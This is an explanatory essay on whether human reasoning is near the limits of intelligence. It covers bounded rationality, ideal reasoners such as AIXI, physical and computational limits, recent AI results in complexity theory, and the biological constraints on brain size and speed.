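# Are humans near the peak of intelligence? The limits of human reasoning, the value of faster thinking, and the need for experiments

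## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and psychologists have long studied the limits of human reasoning, and economists and computer scientists have studied them since the 1950s. The main question is how close people come to the best reasoning any mind could do. It usually comes with a practical question about how much faster science and technology would advance if something thought better than people do, or just faster. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made both questions pressing, because machines now outperform people at a growing number of mental tasks and researchers disagree about how many more will follow.

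Some people think that minds far more intelligent than ours are possible and would quickly transform science. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, states flatly that AI has no ceiling at human level. Its example is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the wider outlook into three claims. The first is that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that this loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The third is that those systems will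 transform the world soon after they arrive, perhaps producing a century of technological progress in a decade.

The opponents fall into two groups. One thinks people are already near the useful limit of intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that there are few real-world mental tasks in which human limits matter so much that AI can leave people far behind. Their test cases are forecasting and persuasion. The other group thinks science has to wait for results from the world, however good the thinking is. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, begins with OpenAI's models solving the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics in 88 hours, but counters that the more you know, the harder it becomes to learn more. Steven Novella, in the blog post *Peak Intelligence* (2019), compared the likely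 future of science to wading into molasses, where researchers never stop completely but work harder and harder for smaller returns. He added that people in the middle of such a trend can't tell how far along they are.

### Three questions inside one

When a patient's symptoms are puzzling, a better diagnostician might see the answer in the same chart that stumped a colleague. A faster one might reach the same answer as a colleague, but by noon instead of by Friday. Sometimes neither can make progress until the biopsy results come back.

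Quality of reasoning is how good the conclusions are for a given amount of thinking. Speed is how much thinking a mind does per hour. The biopsy also shows the need for data, which raises the question of how far better or faster reasoning can replace new observations and experiments. Sample efficiency links quality and data. It is how well a learner performs for a given amount of data or number of trials. A reasoner who learns more from each experiment needs fewer of them, but may still need many. At any moment, one input tends to limit progress. Economists call this the binding constraint, and adding more of the other inputs helps little while it remains. On the day of the biopsy, the binding constraint is the laboratory, so a second brilliant doctor would not help.

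Some people give a high answer to one of the three questions and a low answer to another. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI models to become superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, which would make experiments on new models far easier to run. He doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature, so his answer is high on speed but low on quality. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that even unbounded cognitive ability would not bring unbounded skill in dealing with the world, because some things resist prediction.

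Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people are slow but don't think it matters much. They say that most areas require neither fast reactions nor long chains of rapid calculation, and that where a job does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest. This argument works better for reflexes and arithmetic than for research. A scientist who could do a year's thinking in a week might gain a great deal, or hardly anything if most of the year would have been spent waiting for results. Which is more common depends on how much research needs new data, and thinking about reaction times can't settle that.

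### Intelligence and the ideal reasoner

In this dispute, intelligence means the ability to draw good conclusions from available information and use them to choose well, across a wide range of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor dislike the word because they say intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, especially between species. They think it is more useful to track power, the ability to change one's environment. Knowledge and tools have made humans far more powerful since prehistory, with almost no change in their biology.

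Scott Alexander and his co-writers replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that there may be no good answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who declined to say so would make bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew. That seems right, though the point about single scales still holds for close cases. The economist Herbert Simon guessed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that a computer and a person taking the same broad intelligence test would each look like a genius on some parts and a moron on others. Theorists have proposed formal measures that add up performance over all possible tasks, but it is easier to start with one task at a time and ask how far a person falls short of an ideal reasoner.

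An ideal reasoner is an imagined agent that draws the best possible conclusions from the information it has, however much computing this takes. It can't gather more information. Given the doctor's chart, it knows what is in the chart and whatever follows from that, but not the biopsy result. The gap between a person and an ideal reasoner with the same information therefore measures how much better thinking could add without better instruments.

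It also matters whether the human in the comparison has tools. *The end of science?* (2023), a paper on whether some truths lie beyond human understanding, separates bare brains from "scaffolded" ones, which have outside supports, and hard limits from soft ones. Its test case is quantum mechanics. Paper, for example, lets someone who can do little long division in their head do any amount of it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent. But on that comparison people can hardly ever fall behind, since they can use every new machine. Chess, which the same essay discusses, is an awkward case because the human in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

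### Simon's bounded rationality

Simon's paper argues against economic theory's model of a person, "economic man", who is close to an ideal reasoner. Economic man knows the relevant facts about his surroundings, has a stable ranking of what he wants, and can calculate which available action gets him highest on that ranking. For each action *a*, he multiplies the value of each possible outcome, *V(s)*, by its probability given that action, *P*ₐ*(s)*, and adds up the products. He then takes the action with the largest total. To do this he must put a value on every possible outcome, compare any two of them, and assign a definite probability to each. Simon found no evidence that people do these calculations when they face choices of any complexity.

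Simon's replacement is called bounded rationality. It holds that real agents decide with limited information, time and computing power, and should be judged accordingly. In the simplest version, outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the agent looks through its options in turn and takes the first satisfactory one. The threshold, or "aspiration level", rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't. In a companion paper of 1956, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon called this "satisficing" and contrasted it with optimizing. The paper's title also reflects the idea that an agent's surroundings matter as much as its mind, which Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts among the most important points in Simon's theory. Depending on the setting, an agent that uses a crude rule may lose almost nothing or a great deal.

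Simon used the example of selling a house. Offers arrive in sequence, and the owner must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A perfect calculator can solve this by working backward from the last day. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the owner has to sell by the third day. On day three he takes whatever comes, which averages $15,000. On day two he should therefore refuse anything below $15,000, and with that rule he can expect $16,250. So on day one he should hold out for more than $16,250. The arithmetic is easy, but as Simon pointed out, it requires virtually complete information about future offers, which a real owner doesn't have. He starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts. A cleverer owner could do the arithmetic faster but still wouldn't know the market, so in this example the person falls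 short of economic man mostly because he lacks data.

In chess, by contrast, all the information is already on the board, and the difficulty is computing what follows from it. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal lines of play for the next eight moves by each side from a middle-game position. In each of two test positions, he had to examine fewer than a hundred lines, because he looked only for moves that lead to a clearly won position and dropped a move as soon as a good reply to it appeared. This shortcut reduced only the amount of computing. It lets the player find a good move but doesn't guarantee that the move is the best one.

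Near the end of the paper, Simon separates two questions that people still confuse. The first is how an agent should behave, given its limits. The second is how someone could raise those limits so that the agent acted better, as judged from "the mountain-top of a more complete model". People might do very well by the first standard and still fall far short by the second. Psychologists who call human thinking "resource-rational" are addressing the first question. They mean that it makes the best use of limited time and computing, once the resources used by thinking are weighed against its benefits. Whether a different mind could do much better belongs to the second question. Machines are bounded too, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) bases an account of AI agents on the same idea.

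### Chess, writing and medicine

Human ability has different kinds of limits, and more intelligence would not loosen them all equally. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, list computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing), and knowledge limits (medical research). His thesis is that most tasks aren't like chess.

In chess, more computing power leads directly to better moves. The blog Second Thoughts explains that the game is so hard to foresee that even a player with very good judgement benefits from exploring thousands of separate lines, which people do badly. On a podcast from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Narayanan said that people who believe superintelligence is coming soon tend to picture most tasks this way. Chess programs reached human level and then far surpassed it with better hardware and, later, better algorithms.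 Narayanan thinks real-world tasks differ because they require common sense and an understanding of vague instructions. Still, the chess-like class may be bigger than he shows on his slide. Once someone has stated a mathematical problem, a proof also requires no information from the outside world, so the Navier-Stokes result belongs in this class.

It is harder to judge how close humans are to the peak in writing, because a novel has no winning position apart from what readers make of it, and those readers are human too. More intelligence would surely help a writer with research, consistency and output, and probably with quality too, since readers can admire a book they could never have written. Beyond some level, more intelligence may stop helping. *Davidmanheim's Shortform* (Davidmanheim, 2025) contrasts chess, where superhuman play is still recognisably chess, with domains that may have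 no such bounds. Davidmanheim suggests that a superhuman composer might stir us by breaking our rules, while a still more intelligent one might write music that sounds to us like static, and we could not tell whether it was genius or gibberish. He is unsure whether such levels of ability exist. Whether they do hardly matters for anything made for people to use, since a city so strange that its residents can't find their way around, his other example, is a bad city.

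Medical research seeks facts that nobody has yet, such as whether a drug prevents strokes over five years. Deducing the answer from first principles would take a far fuller knowledge of the body than biologists have. A better reasoner could pick more promising drugs, design trials that enroll fewer patients needlessly, and learn more from old records, but it would still have to wait five years for the result. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the social harms of experimenting on people put hard limits on how fast we can gain this sort of knowledge, from drug testing to economic policy.

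The AI Futures Project writers reply that this assumes machines will keep needing as much data as they do now, or at least will never need less than people do. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, yet some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. If there is a universal limit on how fast anything can learn, the writers see no reason for it to be at the human level. The example is good evidence that learning to drive need not take two decades, but weaker evidence that machines can do without data, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years watching things move. One can also try to loosen the constraint itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat the bottleneck in clinical trials as only the start of the analysis. They ask what prevents drugs from being tested in computer simulation and how regulators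 might work differently.

### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Chance sets another kind of limit. If a coin lands heads on 70% of throws, a person who predicts heads every time will be right 70% of the time over a long run. Someone who tries to imitate the coin, predicting heads at random on 70% of throws, will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). In general, a person who predicts heads with probability *q* is right with probability 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is largest when *q* is 1, so nobody can beat 70%. Anyone who always predicts heads is already at the peak for this task, and neither a better brain nor more time to think between throws would help.

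The remaining 30% is irreducible error, which even the best possible prediction would have because the available information does not settle the outcome. A camera that measured the coin's spin as it left the thumb might allow better calls and raise the ceiling, because it would add to the available information.

A small change to the game adds learning. Suppose the caller knows that the coin favours one side 70 to 30, but not which side. A caller who watches five throws and picks the side that came up more often will be right about 84% of the time. With twenty-five throws, that rises to about 98%. An ideal reasoner with no other clue could do no better from the same throws, because the number of heads and tails contains all the information the throws give about which side the coin favours. Even that reasoner would need the twenty extra throws to get from 84% to 98%.

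In the coin example, the 70% is given. For elections, wars or the course of a disease, nobody is given the equivalent number, so people disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor think irreducible error is high in many areas and that people are essentially at the limit. The AI Futures Project writers agree that such error exists but see no reason to place it at human level. They observe that greater geniuses keep surpassing earlier ones, and they compare treating the current best as the limit to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. The history does show that people declare the limit too early, but it can't show how much room for improvement is left. For some tasks, such as predicting the coin, there is none. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that the limits to prediction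 are very real but judges that in practice they do little to constrain what AI could do.

The amount of chance probably varies enormously even among questions that look alike, as Alexander argues in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so a football result is close to a coin toss by design, and even the best forecaster can add only a little. The question of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may be at the other extreme. He suggests that someone who truly understood both AI and economics might know nearly everything about the answer, and that the rest of us would be unsure almost entirely because we lack that understanding.

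## Theory: how good could any reasoner be?

Anyone can work out the best possible score for predicting a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Doing this for all tasks at once is much harder, but in 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Legg-Hutter score to mark the far end of a scale that runs from human-level AI up through superintelligence. The paper's coauthors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, include Legg and Hutter themselves.

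### The Legg-Hutter score

The score treats every task as an environment, meaning anything that takes in an agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards. A chess opponent is an environment, and so is a maze or a stock market. Only computable environments count, which are those that a computer program could simulate. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

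The symbol π stands for the agent's rule for choosing an action given everything it has seen. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of its weighted rewards across environments.

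Besides keeping an infinite sum finite, the weights allow some learners to do better than others on average. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that if all possible problems count equally, every learner has the same average performance. For each world in which the past is a good guide to the future, there is another in which it misleads. Giving simple environments more weight means assuming that the world has patterns short enough to find, as scientists also do.

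### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Hutter also described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. AIXI uses a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A Solomonoff predictor starts with every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing its data. A program of length ℓ bits gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ). When an observation arrives, the predictor drops every program that would have produced something else. If a program only gives probabilities, such as one for a biased coin, the predictor multiplies its weight by the probability it gave the observation. The predictor then averages the remaining programs' predictions of what comes next, using their current weights.

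Suppose the data so far are 0101010101, and only two programs still fit. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 25-bit program prints 01 five times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives odds of 32,768 to 1 that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

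Solomonoff proved that the errors of this method have a finite total. Let *p* be the true probability that the next digit is a 1, and *m* the probability that the predictor gives it. Then, over every prediction it will ever make:

expected sum of (m − p)² ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2) / 2

The proof relies on the true rule's starting weight, which is at least 2^(−K(μ)). The predictor therefore always gives the whole run of data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability the true rule gives it. Compared with someone who knew the rule from the start, it can lose at most K(μ) bits over all time. For a rule of 1,000 bits, the sum of squared errors is at most about 347. The expected number of digits on which the predictor is off by more than ten percentage points is therefore under 35,000, or about four kilobytes of data, however long it runs. The coin's irreducible 30% doesn't count as error, because the formula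 compares the predictor's odds with the true odds.

This affects how far thinking can replace data, because an ideal learner's errors depend on how complicated the truth is. The learner needs very few observations to learn a simple truth, but nobody knows how long the shortest program for a living cell or an economy would be. The bound also doesn't limit when the errors occur, so if a rule changes in a hundred years, the learner will make errors then.

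AIXI adds choice to prediction. At each step it considers every plan, works out the total reward the plan would earn in each environment not yet ruled out, and picks the plan π with the largest weighted sum, Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ), where w(μ) is the weight left on environment μ after everything seen so far. Then it acts, observes, updates the weights and starts again. Simon's economic man does the same calculation, but AIXI includes every computable world among the possibilities. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because an experiment that is likely to increase later rewards already has a high expected reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent does better on the weighted average, though a specialist can do better in a particular environment. For example, an ordinary chess program would beat AIXI in AIXI's first game, because AIXI would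 still be learning how the pieces move.

No computer can run AIXI. Setting the weights requires determining which programs produce the data seen so far, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. With such a method, someone could write a program that applied it to itself and then did the opposite of whatever it predicted. Programmers can still approximate AIXI by limiting the length and running time of the programs, and the approximations improve as the limits rise. But even listing all the programs of exactly 100 bits, at a trillion per second, would take about 40 billion years.

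The theory has other gaps. AIXI is not computable, so it can't include itself, or another agent like it, among its hypotheses about the world. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the framework to deal with this. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. This choice stops mattering over a long enough run, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice can keep AIXI from ever exploring, because it predicts punishment if it does. Since K(μ) is incomputable, nobody can calculate a person's score. Most of the environments in the sum also resemble nothing in human life. One could count only tasks that people care about, but Genewein and colleagues warn that a strict version would lose many of the optimality guarantees.

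### Kelly's objection to a single scale

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) thinks that ranking minds on one scale is a mistake. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, he argues, because each mind combines many kinds of thinking. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. He adds the engineering rule that you can't optimise every dimension, so a mind built to do everything will do each task worse than a specialist. He also says that every physical quantity known to science is finite, expects intelligence to be finite too, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

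He is right that there is no natural single scale. The Legg-Hutter score is a single number, but it depends on weights that someone has to choose, and different weights can favour different minds. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems will have jagged profiles, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. But one mind can clearly rank above another without an agreed scale, as Mozart does above the tree shrew. If one does better at every task that anybody cares about, it scores higher whatever the weights. The report's definition of superintelligence works roughly this way, since it requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks.

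The rule about trade-offs holds when the amount of material and energy is fixed. With more of either, or with better technology, a designer can improve everything at once. A phone, for example, is now a better calculator, map and music player than the separate devices people carried in 1990. A general system can also be a set of specialists with something that assigns work to each. Kelly grants that machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, and denies only that any single machine does. For the progress of science, a class of machines would be as useful as a single machine that did everything.

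A scale with a maximum can still extend very far. In one of his examples, temperature, a human body is at about 310 kelvins, while physicists at CERN have made matter at more than five trillion. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that there is unlimited room above us, but it is not evidence that the room is small.

### Energy, time and matter

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would bind even a superintelligence: physics, real time, physical manipulation, ignorance, complexity and logic. The physical limits are the easiest to quantify. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must give off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so Landauer's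 limit would allow it roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

A common estimate is that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, which leaves at least seven million permitted erasures for each signal. Nobody knows how many erasures the work of a synapse is worth, or how much better a mind would reason with more of them, so this doesn't mean a 20-watt mind could be millions of times cleverer. But if people are near the peak, the limit on erasures isn't the reason. Bremermann's limit, on how fast matter can compute at all, is even looser, at around 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. The speed of light is a tighter constraint for a very large mind, because one spread around the Earth would need at least a fifteenth of a second to get a message to its far side.

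Real time is a harder constraint in practice. Weather, organisms and economies run at their own pace, and where a simulation isn't precise enough, the only way to learn what they do is to wait. A simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and Kelly argues that we will therefore always have to wait. But the omission matters only if it affects the answer. Astronomers can compute the planets' positions centuries ahead in moments, using little more than their masses and motions. Nobody can yet simplify a human body that much and still predict what it will do. Whether anyone could depends partly on how good the theory is, so better reasoning might shift this limit for some subjects but not others.

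Building things also takes time. Physical manipulation is on the list because some logically possible arrangements of matter can't exist in a finite space with finite energy, and even those that can exist take materials, energy and work to make. Kelly says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. That is too strong, since they might learn more from old collision records. But the Large Hadron Collider took about ten years to build, and much of that time was spent digging, and making and installing magnets.

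### Ignorance and chaos

Any reasoner has incomplete knowledge and imprecise instruments, which severely limits prediction in a chaotic system, where small differences grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at *e* and doubles every two days, so that after *t* days it is *e* × 2^(t/2). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, which happens after 2 × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely adds 2 × log₂(1,000) days, or about 20. Adding another 20 days would require instruments a million times more precise than the original ones.

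Reducing the starting error through better thinking also extends the forecast only logarithmically. A cleverer forecaster might halve that error by combining the existing readings better, and would gain two days. Correcting a faulty model of the system could help more, but only until the measurements became the main source of error. The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than the example. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small disturbances there grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in precision would add less time than the one before, and no instrument could extend detailed forecasts past a fixed horizon.

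Chaos limits prediction and control less than people often suppose. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day fifty years from now, but anyone can predict that July that year will be warmer than January. A reasoner can also steer a chaotic system without long-range forecasts by making frequent small corrections, as a cyclist does to stay upright.

### Which complexity limits still stand?

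Complexity theorists study how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the central example, 3-SAT, with a row of on/off switches. The switches must obey a set of rules, each involving at most three switches. One rule might be that either switch 4 is on or switch 7 is off. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules. Checking one setting is quick, but *n* switches have 2ⁿ settings, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 switches.

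P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no. If they're right, no mind has a method that solves every large 3-SAT problem quickly. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was still no proof on 25 November 2026. Mathematicians have shown that three broad families of proof technique can't provide one.

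In October 2026, algorithms found by AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), on which hundreds of results had relied since 1999. ETH holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed *c* above zero. Loosely, this would mean that a solver always has to try every combination of settings for some fixed fraction of the switches. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new exponent as about *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks as a fraction of *n* as *n* grows.

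Dias and Lima show how one version works, using three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings satisfy both. Because the rules share switch 2, you can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. Instead, you replace switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − *T*) of switch 2 plus *T* of switch 3, and gradually raise *T* from 0 to 1. The count then becomes 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits in two and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From that point and the slope of the line, you can work back to the count of 5 at *T* = 0. The full algorithm does this with much more complicated curves, and most of the computation goes into finding the slopes.

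The refutation makes no difference to any problem that a computer could hold. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better of OpenAI's two algorithms is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and rules, in the picture above). The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The Strong ETH, a more demanding version of the hypothesis, was refuted as well, but the theory needs only modest repairs. Brunner and colleagues go back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out any exponent as low as *n* to a fixed power below 1, such as *n*^0.99. The new algorithms don't violate it, and many of the old results survive under it with slightly weaker numbers.

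Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture, which sets a limit on how efficiently the permanent of a grid of numbers can be computed. The permanent is a sum that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. The conjecture says that no recipe of additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the grid's size. Researchers had long regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P and NP are different from 97% to 95% when ETH was disproved, and he raised it to 96% after Valiant's conjecture was proved.

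Some limits on computation are proven, while others are limits that experts only expect to hold. Confidence in ETH turned out to be misplaced, which is a reason to be wary of treating unproven limits as firm. Even the proven limits usually concern finding exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is as hard as 3-SAT in the worst case, yet in 2006 researchers found a tour for an 85,900-point problem from chip-making and proved it was the shortest. A reasoner with better shortcuts than ours could do a great deal without contradicting any result in the field.

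Logic sets the last limit. Turing's result about programs that never finish applies to every computable mind. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and could be listed by a machine, then some truths about numbers can't be proved from it. A mind can add axioms, but some truths will still be unprovable from the larger set. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks human consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, which would let people escape these results. Few researchers agree, and nobody has found a task in which people do something incomputable.

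### Universal explainers or closed minds?

All these limits apply to people and machines alike. People also disagree about whether some minds could understand truths that ours could not. The physicist David Deutsch says there are no such truths, and in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers". A simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that any other computer can run, and he thinks human understanding became universal in a similar way. In his view, people create explanations by guessing and criticising, and they can apply that process to any part of nature. He concludes that another mind could outdo us only in speed and memory, both of which we can increase with machines.

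The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in a 1989 article on the mind-body problem. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys will never grasp what an electron is, and McGinn saw no reason why evolution should have exempted humans from such limits. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We observe consciousness through introspection and the brain through the senses, but neither shows us both, so he concluded that we can't form a concept that would explain the link. He thought the link was natural and that a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

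One weakness in Deutsch's argument is that a person can run a program without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that someone with pencil and paper could carry out every step of a program that answers Chinese questions in Chinese and still not know a word of the language. Deutsch could reply that the person could also study the program until it made sense, but universality doesn't guarantee that this would work. A difference in "only speed and memory" can also be very large. A computer that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does more in a day than a person doing one a second could finish in two trillion years.

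Minds can also differ in ways other than speed and memory. Two Solomonoff-style learners with the same hardware but different starting weights on hypotheses can need very different amounts of data to find the same rule. Deutsch would call this a difference in software and say that people can change theirs, as they did when they learned statistics. That may be true of methods that can be taught, but it's harder to believe that people can change whatever lets one student see a pattern in three examples when another needs thirty.

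McGinn's position is very hard to test, because a question that humans can't answer would look just like one that nobody has answered yet. In 1835 Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, and about 25 years later chemists were determining it from starlight. Comte lacked data rather than concepts, so his mistake is only a reason to be careful about saying "never". Daniel Dennett made the better objection that monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, because they can't even ask about them, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. McGinn could reply that asking a question takes less ability than answering it, and nothing rules that out.

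AI proofs provide a small test of McGinn's view. If he is right about people in general, machines should eventually produce results that we can't understand however much they are explained. The ETH result wasn't one of these, since within weeks Dias and Lima had explained the main idea of its sixty-page machine-made proof to readers who know little beyond what a satisfiability problem is. This mildly supports Deutsch, though the machine was working on a question people had posed, with concepts people had invented, and had learned from what people had written. A fairer test would use a machine that formed its own concepts.

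Even if Deutsch is right, people could be very far from the peak. A truth that would take us ten thousand years to find is within our reach in his sense, but a mind that found it in an afternoon would be a much better reasoner.

### How far below the limits are people?

Genewein and colleagues admit that their list of limits doesn't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could, say, cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they base this on the practical advantages of digital minds, which engineers can copy, speed up and give more memory. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also allows for an upper limit on AI capability but doesn't say how high it would be.

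These limits don't depend on how clever people are, and the distance between people and the limits varies with the task. For the 70% coin, it is zero. In long-range weather forecasting, the best forecasters may be a few days short of the limit. In mathematics, the gap was at least wide enough that a refutation of ETH went unfound for 27 years. No theorem gives an average of these distances or shows which is typical of the problems people most want to solve.

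## Biology: what shaped and limits the human brain

The human brain is nowhere near the physical limits on computing. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a measurement by the Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues, who found that blowflies spend about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules on each bit of visual information, more than ten million times Landauer's limit. Biologists who say the brain is close to a limit mean a tighter one, set by its living cells and the energy they need.

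### What a bigger or faster brain would cost

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest. In newborns the share is 65%, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), by the science writer Douglas Fox. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022) reports that in underfed mice the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses less energy by representing information less precisely. But how much energy a brain can have depends on the food supply. A second 20-watt brain would need about 410 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in a large sandwich. Needing that much extra food might have killed a forager in a bad winter, but most people now can easily get it.

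Wiring is a harder problem. Giving each of *U* units in a brain its own connection to every other unit would take *U*(*U* − 1) connections, so a thousand units would need 999,000 and two thousand would need almost four million. Real brains avoid this by grouping cells into clusters, with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. Even so, *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) shows that wiring takes up a larger share of the space in larger brains. White matter, which carries the long-distance connections, makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's.

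Signals also have further to go in a bigger brain. They travel along axons, the long fibres that lead out of nerve cells, and thicker axons carry them faster. Without insulation, speed rises only with the square root of the width, so doubling the width makes the signal about 40% faster but doubles the energy used and quadruples the space. An insulating layer called myelin makes an axon about ten times faster at the same width (Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, 1995), but a brain can make that gain only once.

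Smaller cells would shorten the distances signals travel, but very thin axons are unreliable. An axon fires when tiny valves in its surface, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. Heat sometimes opens a channel at random. This does no harm in a thick axon, which has many channels, but a very thin axon has so few that one random opening can set off a false signal. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated an axon 0.2 micrometres wide and found about one false signal a second. Timing errors also lost about a quarter of the information within two millimetres. Below about 0.1 micrometres, false signals become so common that the axon is useless. Some of the brain's most important axons average only 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres, so they could not be much thinner.

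Heat and birth are probably looser limits. Cochrane and colleagues calculated that the human brain could grow to at least ten times its present diameter before overheating stopped it, though blood vessels would fill half the skull before then. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes how the female pelvis changed and births came earlier as brain size roughly tripled. But brains keep growing after birth, and Hofman doubts that the birth canal limits adult brain size.

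### Near the limit for brains built this way

Hofman used the growth rates of cortex and wiring to model ever larger primate brains. In the model, the parts of the brain outside the cortex reach their greatest volume when the whole brain is about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of today's human brain. In larger brains the cortex crowds them out, and by about 8,750 cubic centimetres they are gone. Hofman takes 3,500 cubic centimetres as the size at which processing power peaks. But his model extends trends from living primates to brains more than twice as big as any of theirs, and it predicts volumes rather than how well such a brain would think.

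Cochrane and colleagues found less room for improvement. They calculated that a brain with four times the volume would process information only about 25% faster, and that extra blood vessels would cut the gain to 15%. They concluded that the human brain is at or near the limit of what neurons can do. However, they defined intelligence by how much memory a brain can compare with its surroundings in a given time. This definition excludes how good the method of comparison is, so learning statistics would not count as becoming more intelligent.

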